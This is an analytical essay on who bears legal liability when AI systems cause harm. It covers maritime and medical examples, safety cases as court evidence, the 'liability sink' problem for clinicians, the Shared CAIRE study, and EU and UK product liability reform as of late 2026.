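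A lawyer for the dead sailors' families would probably start with the cameras' dirty lenses. Porter and colleagues observe that these are much easier to explain to a judge than the AI system's failure, which may be extremely complicated to trace back to a person or company. They then assume that the families win a claim against the ship's manufacturer, in negligence or under the product liability statute, so the example does not show that such a claim would succeed.

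There may also be criminal charges, including gross negligence manslaughter, corporate manslaughter and offences under the Merchant Shipping Act 1995. Regulations from 1996 make the owner criminally liable if the ship breaks the collision rules, unless the owner took all reasonable precautions. The prosecution does not have to prove a guilty state of mind. This is fairly close to the York proposal for statutory vicarious liability, which would hold the owner responsible for the machine's conduct. The families would still need a civil claim.

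The salt makes the example easier than many real cases. If the lenses had been clean, and the system had failed only because a wave partly hid the other vessel at an unusual angle, the owner would have done nothing wrong, and the operator still could not have sent a signal. The families' negligence claim would then depend on whether the manufacturer or the developer should have foreseen this kind of failure and done more to prevent it. Porter and colleagues raise the question of the manufacturer's foresight but do not answer it.

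The team insists that liability must trace back to people or institutions, unless we accept that sometimes no one is responsible. This is a reasonable moral demand, but English tort law does not always meet it because of the liability gap. Investigators can use the framework to see where the law falls short, but it cannot get the families compensation.

### Use by engineers

Ryan and colleagues turned the framework into a method of safety analysis. The analyst diagrams the roles, tasks and resources in a system, then goes through them with prompts such as "insufficient" and "conflict" to find what could go wrong. Ryan and colleagues applied the method to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and to a system that predicts further illnesses in people with type 2 diabetes. The diabetes diagram includes good practice for developing AI but shows nobody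 with the task of producing it, because there was no established guidance for AI medical devices.

There is still little evidence that the method works. Ryan and colleagues relied partly on expert and peer review, and note that they could test their diabetes analysis properly only if the system were later involved in an accident. Porter and colleagues also cite a 2025 application to biased predictions, led by their co-author Ryan. A useful test would be to give two separate teams the same accident and see whether they draw similar diagrams.

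The legal survey of inspection robots by Gheraibia and colleagues also led to guidance for engineers in the RIMA project's *Understanding the requirements of rules and regulations*. The guidance explains that liability varies between EU countries, and that the applicable law may depend on where the damage happened, where the robot was used, or where its maker is based. Users must operate a robot with reasonable care, but as robots become more autonomous it gets harder to say whether the user, the programmer or the manufacturer was at fault.

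This guidance could mislead where it suggests that the EU's product liability rules may not apply to commercial inspection robots because the rules focus on consumers. The 1985 directive limits claims for damaged property to things meant for private use, but it has no such limit for death or personal injury. A passer-by injured by a defective inspection drone could therefore rely on the directive, even if the drone was built only for industry.

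### Explaining an accident and being liable for it

*Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies* (Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2022), a short comment that Morgan co-wrote, argues that "accountability" can mean either giving an explanation or being held responsible. Someone who has to explain an accident may not have to pay for it. An engineer, for example, may have to give evidence in court even though only the engineer's employer owed the victim a duty.

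Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of explanation. Suppose an AI system recommends insulin. A description states what it recommended, and a causal explanation might be that the insulin lowered the patient's glucose. A normative explanation gives reasons why insulin was the right choice, such as that simpler treatments had failed. Software tools for explaining AI can describe which data influenced a recommendation and give some idea of the causes, but people have to supply the reasons why it was right. The researchers worry that companies will use technical explanations to avoid facing the consequences.

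They add that the law requires normative explanations only in some cases. Strict liability, such as an employer's vicarious liability, does not require them. But the claim seems doubtful for most accidents, because victims usually sue in negligence, and the defendant will in practice have to justify its decisions. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* makes a related argument that deciding who is to blame requires different information from deciding who must compensate the victim.

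### What can a safety case prove in court?

A safety case is largely a normative explanation, since it gives a company's reasons for believing that its system was safe enough to use. Ryan and colleagues expect courts to use safety cases to work out how and where a risk materialised. They think a person who diligently assessed the risks and followed good practice could argue that liability would be unreasonable. They cite no judgment in which a court accepted this argument about an AI system.

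A safety case could help either side. A manufacturer can use it to show what it tested and why it thought the remaining risk acceptable. A claimant can use it to show that the manufacturer knew about a hazard or overlooked one that any competent engineer would have listed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how engineers revise a safety case from early development until the system is retired. The date of each version matters because a negligence claim depends on what the manufacturer should have known at the time. A version written after the accident is little evidence of that, but an earlier one might show that the manufacturer should have recalled the product.

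Published methods may also become evidence. Ryan and colleagues note that a field's guidance can decide a liability claim. A claimant's expert might ask why a manufacturer did not follow SACE, the programme's own method, or an equivalent. However, one university's guidance would carry less weight than an agreed industry standard.

A safety case matters more if the court is willing to infer negligence from the accident itself. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses an American doctrine that applies to accidents of a kind that ordinarily happen only through negligence. The defendant must then show that it took adequate care, and a safety case would be an obvious way to do so. English judges can draw a similar inference, but the claimant still has to prove the case overall.

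The claimant may also have to overcome a presumption in UK law that computers work reliably. *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* (2025) warns that this presumption, combined with the difficulty of explaining deep learning, makes it very hard for a car's user to blame faulty AI. A safety case that lists the system's known errors would be useful evidence against the presumption, if the claimant can obtain it and afford an expert to interpret it.

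A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe under stated conditions, so it does not establish that the system behaved safely on the day of an accident or what caused the injury. It is also little help against a claim under the Consumer Protection Act, where liability does not depend on fault, although the test results may still be relevant to whether the product was defective.

A court should also be cautious about a document that a company wrote to justify its own product. Independent review by a regulator would make it more convincing. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes safety cases for general-purpose AI as contested and not yet widely used. It cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which published their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. A more basic difficulty is that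 engineers originally designed safety cases for predictable systems with clear specifications, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains.

A thorough and accurate safety case may even make it harder for some victims to sue in negligence, because the manufacturer has already documented why it was reasonable to accept the risk that injured them.

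## Who is liable when a clinician uses an AI system's advice?

In their 2024 paper on "liability sinks", Lawton and colleagues argue that the law may be unfair to clinicians who use AI advice. They give the example of a system that reads a diabetic patient's electronic record and recommends insulin. The doctor can accept the recommendation or choose another treatment, but cannot inspect how the system reached it. Because the doctor has the final say, they may draw liability away from the people who designed, bought and installed the system, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a computer component.

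The doctor knows things the record leaves out, such as the patient's worries about starting insulin. But the doctor may not know what data the developer used to train the system, or that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The system's recommendation may also lead the doctor to question a sound judgement. Lawton and colleagues expect this arrangement to become normal in the UK. Under NHS England's guidance, a health professional must take the final decision. Developers can also get a tool to market faster and more cheaply if they present it as support for clinicians than as a diagnostic device.

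Doctors also often blame themselves after an error that harms a patient, and some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. They can usually at least learn from the mistake, but if nobody can explain why the AI system was wrong, the only lesson may be to stop using it.

### Why the doctor is the easiest target

A patient will usually find it easier to sue the doctor than the developer. The court can compare the treatment with what a competent doctor would have done, without asking how the software works. The doctor's employer is vicariously liable and can afford to pay. To sue the developer, the patient would have to find and prove a defect in an opaque system, and standalone software probably falls outside the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Lawton and colleagues also consider a claim against the hospital for training its staff badly, and one against a regulator, which they think would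 be a stretch.

A hospital that has compensated the patient can seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. But it must show that the developer was also liable for the harm, so it faces the difficulties that the patient avoided by suing the doctor. The developer's contract may also exclude such a claim. If a court awards £400,000 for an error caused mostly by the software, the hospital may have to pay all of it.

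The phrase "liability sink" is a little misleading about who loses money. Medical Protection's *“Widening gulf” between AI and the law could leave NHS and doctors exposed to claims* (2026) accepts that taxpayers would pay for claims against the NHS, while clinicians in private practice rely on their own insurance or indemnity. An employed doctor mainly risks a finding of fault and the stress and professional consequences that follow.

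A doctor is not liable just because a treatment turned out badly, a limit on the argument that its supporters sometimes leave out. If the doctor was careless and the software was also at fault, the hospital pays the developer's share, and the doctor is a liability sink. If the doctor relied on the tool reasonably, the problem is instead the liability gap, and the patient bears the loss.

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a 69-year-old woman taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system recommends a higher dose, her GP follows the advice, and a week later she is in hospital with a serious bleed. Medical Protection warns that the GP could be wholly liable. But a court would first ask whether a competent GP, knowing about the recent illness, would have questioned the increase.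 If not, the GP has a good defence, and the patient would find it harder to get compensation.

### The *Bolam* test

English courts apply the *Bolam* test, under which a doctor was not careless if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. In the original 1957 case, a patient had electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and the convulsions caused severe injuries. Medical practice varied at the time, and the court found no negligence. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords made clear that the supporting opinion must also have a logical basis. A doctor can therefore win even if most colleagues would have acted differently, but cannot rely on an illogical practice just because it is common.

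A doctor could fail the test by using AI or by not using it. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t* suggests that courts will ask whether relying on the tool was logical, whether it was the right tool, and whether the clinician entered the correct data. CMS's *UKJT consultation* says a doctor may also be negligent for not using AI if a reasonable professional would have used it.

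Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that accuracy alone can never oblige a doctor to follow an AI system's advice, because a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient. Berz would require regulatory approval, an explanation that the doctor can understand in clinical terms, and endorsement by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance to the NHS. If all three exist, a doctor who rejects the advice should, in Berz's view, have to give a reason.

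Endorsement would also protect doctors who follow the advice. Berz thinks relying on a tool recommended by NICE would normally be reasonable, provided the doctor respects its stated limits and pays attention to the individual patient. Clear guidance could therefore do a lot to stop doctors becoming liability sinks, even without new legislation. But it would not help a patient whose doctor reasonably followed endorsed advice that was wrong.

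### Designs that leave the decision open

Lawton and colleagues think a different kind of AI system would also help. Their first alternative predicts what would happen under each treatment but recommends none. For the diabetic patient, it might estimate future blood test results and the risk of a heart attack with and without insulin. The doctor and patient would then discuss the figures and decide together.

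In the second, the system also talks to the patient. It might ask about the patient's fears of starting insulin, then give the doctor its recommendation and an account of the conversation. The doctor would treat this like the opinion of another member of the clinical team.

Lawton and colleagues acknowledge that the doctor would still be liable for a careless decision under both designs. They argue that doctors would accept this liability more readily because they would understand the decision and have real control over it. That is plausible for the first design, but in the second the doctor still receives a recommendation from a system that nobody can fully inspect, so the original problem partly remains.

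### The Shared CAIRE study

The Shared CAIRE project tested these ideas with 21 NHS clinicians, who ranged from specialty trainees to consultants. Lawton and colleagues published the results in their 2025 white paper. The team compared six designs, which they call models:

| Model | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | There is no AI |
| 2. Prevalent | Recommends a treatment, which the clinician accepts or replaces |
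| 3. No recommendation | Highlights useful information, such as risk figures |
| 4. Recommendation with information | Highlights information and recommends a treatment |
| 5. Conversational, for efficiency | Agrees a decision with the patient, which the clinician approves or rejects |
| 6. Conversational, for quality | Talks to the patient, then gives the clinician a transcript and a recommendation before they meet |

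Each clinician worked through three scenarios in their own specialty, with a different model each time. In diabetes, they had to decide whether to start insulin, and in obstetrics, whether to advise a caesarean section. Actors played the patients, and the team simulated the AI system by writing its outputs in advance. In each specialty, the system's advice agreed with clinical guidance in one scenario, contradicted it in another, and oversimplified a case with no clear answer in the third.

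The clinicians generally preferred Model 3. They liked seeing risk figures but wanted to know where the numbers came from. Recommendations made some of them uneasy, especially recommendations they disagreed with. One obstetrics doctor began to "second guess" a sound judgement because the system suggested a vaginal birth. Everyone who used Model 5 chose to see the patient rather than just approve what the system had agreed.

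Every participant expected to be liable if a patient came to harm after a consultation that used AI, though one made an exception for a system that dealt with the patient without a clinician. This shows how exposed doctors feel, but it is poor evidence of the law. The white paper says their belief is correct, but they would be liable only if they had been negligent.

The team also worries about "algorithmic deference", in which a clinician knowingly follows second-best advice because rejecting it would be harder to defend. They cite research in which jurors thought it more reasonable to accept an AI system's advice than to reject it, even when the advice was unusual. But in England, judges decide clinical negligence cases without juries.

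One of the white paper's examples is also doubtful. A diabetes doctor felt under pressure to start a patient on insulin and would otherwise have continued with lifestyle changes. According to the study's design, the AI system's advice in that scenario agreed with clinical guidance, so the pressure may well have improved the decision.

### What did the reviewers think?

To get some idea of how the *Bolam* test might apply, the team asked other clinicians to read transcripts of the consultations. The white paper gives their number as both 27 and 28, but its total of 81 reviews fits 27 people reading three transcripts each.

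The reviewers agreed with the outcome in 73% of cases, and in 81% they thought colleagues would agree. These figures don't show how many decisions would pass the *Bolam* test, because a reviewer can disagree with a decision and still think a responsible doctor could have made it. The white paper also combines all six models in one agreement rate, and only 6% of the reviews concerned the model without AI, so it provides little basis for judging whether AI made decisions better or worse.

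When the team asked where responsibility would lie if the patient came to harm, 45% of the answers (30 of 67) named the clinician. Lawton and colleagues say that reviewers "strongly felt" that the clinician would be responsible, which overstates a figure below half. Another 27% gave other answers, for example that the hospital trust would be responsible or that it would depend on the harm. The question was about "responsibility", which need not mean legal liability.

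The white paper appears to mislabel some of its figures on telling patients about the AI. In 41 of 53 consultations, the clinician did not tell the actor about it. The paper gives "disclosure" rates of 28 out of 35 for diabetes and 13 out of 18 for obstetrics, but these also add up to 41. They must be the consultations in which the clinician said nothing, so disclosure was actually more common in obstetrics.

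Lawton and colleagues recommend largely letting clinicians decide whether to tell patients about AI use, with guidance on the critical cases in which patients should always know. Berz is stricter and says patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment. If a system is known to be less accurate for a group the patient belongs to, the doctor may have a legal duty to mention it, and this could apply to the insulin example.

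The study tested scripted outputs on 21 clinicians from two specialties, so it is most useful for showing how doctors react to different designs. It can't show how often a working system would mislead them or how a judge would rule.

### Should AI tools only give information?

The white paper makes two main legal recommendations. The first is that AI tools should give clinicians information and should not recommend treatment. The second is that health services should not deploy systems that make recommendations until product liability is reformed so that developers can share the cost of errors.

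The first recommendation depends on a distinction between information and advice that is hard to maintain. If a tool reports a high risk score and the hospital's protocol requires treatment above that score, the tool has in effect recommended treatment. Lawton and colleagues warn hospitals to avoid this. Information can also put pressure on doctors. The white paper reports that one doctor felt guilty and exposed for disagreeing with the system in a consultation that used Model 3.

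The liability problem remains even when a tool only provides information. In Medical Protection's other hypothetical case, AI screens a chest X-ray and highlights nothing unusual. This reassures a radiologist, who misses signs of lung cancer. The radiologist faces the claim even though the system recommended no treatment.

The biggest objection to a strict information-only rule is that patients could lose good advice. Berz cites Microsoft's 2025 results for its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which correctly diagnosed up to 85% of case studies, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. It also reached correct diagnoses at a lower cost. Because a diagnosis often determines the treatment, the rule could keep such a system out of hospitals or make it much less useful.

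Good results on case studies may not carry over to a busy ward. Berz cites other research in which AI models used in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. But Berz describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which people and AI together were more accurate than either alone, which is a reason to let doctors see the system's advice.

The recommendation makes more sense for the decisions that Shared CAIRE studied. Whether to have a caesarean after a traumatic birth depends partly on what the patient wants, and the electronic record may contain little about that. Diagnosing cancer is different, because there is a right answer and the patient wants the doctor to find it. A blanket rule treats these decisions alike. It also protects clinicians, possibly at patients' expense, which calls for some caution because a foundation linked to a doctors' protection society funded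 the project.

The white paper contains a better short-term solution. Hospitals could buy a system that makes recommendations if the developer agreed to indemnify them for harm caused by following the system's advice. This needs no legislation, and a developer confident in its product should be able to price the risk. But many hospitals may struggle to get such terms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

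### Pooling the risk

Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham propose that clinicians and software companies both pay into an insurance scheme for harm related to AI, with contributions based on actuarial estimates of risk. In *Accidental injustice* (Fotheringham and Smith, 2024), they argue that clinicians would otherwise probably be held solely negligent for harm from software defects. They want law reform to consider pooled insurance, together with detailed professional guidance.

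The table compares this with present law and with a reform that treats standalone software as a product. It assumes that the developer was not negligent.

| | Present law | Reformed product liability | Risk pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless doctor, defective software | Hospital pays | Hospital and developer can share the cost | Pool pays |
| Careful doctor, defective software | Probably nobody pays | Developer pays | Pool pays, if it covers harm without negligence |
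| Careful doctor, software wrong but not defective | Nobody pays | Nobody pays | Pool pays, if it covers harm without negligence |

The last row matters because a wrong answer does not prove that a system is defective. If a system is right 80% of the time, a court might decide that nobody was entitled to expect better. A pool could compensate patients harmed by its wrong answers without an argument about what counts as defective.

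The pool's weakness is that a developer with a dangerous product might pay little more than one with a safe product. Insurers could charge according to each company's record, but new systems have no record and frequent updates make old data less useful. Product liability puts more direct pressure on the company that can fix the software. The pool could also work alongside product liability by paying the patient promptly and then recovering money from a developer whose product was defective.

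### Reform as of December 2026

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 now expressly treats software, including standalone AI systems, as a product. Medical Protection's policy paper explains that courts must consider updates and learning after sale when they decide whether a product is defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either one where it is at least probable. Companies can't use contracts to escape this liability.

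Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies only to products marketed after that date, as Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* notes, so the old rules will still cover many systems already in hospitals. Great Britain does not have to adopt the directive. Medical Protection expects it to apply in Northern Ireland from the same date under the post-Brexit arrangements, which would give patients there a better claim than patients in Great Britain.

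The British government has not yet changed the law. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, described the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose" in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). It opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, even when they are downloaded. Courts could presume a defect where the evidence is exceptionally difficult, unless the producer proved otherwise. The existing defences would remain, with changes for digital products.

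These proposals would meet much of Medical Protection's June 2026 call for legislation making AI systems products subject to strict liability. It described the present position as "inequitable" and argued that shared liability would encourage doctors to use AI and developers to make it safer. The change would benefit its members, as well as patients whose doctors had done nothing wrong. The health department replied that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, was drafting guidance on AI liability, according to Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*.

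Reform would help hospitals even if patients kept suing doctors, because a hospital could more easily show that the developer was also liable and claim a contribution. But the Law Commission does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. If health services followed the white paper literally, they would probably have to wait until at least 2028 to use AI systems that recommend treatment.
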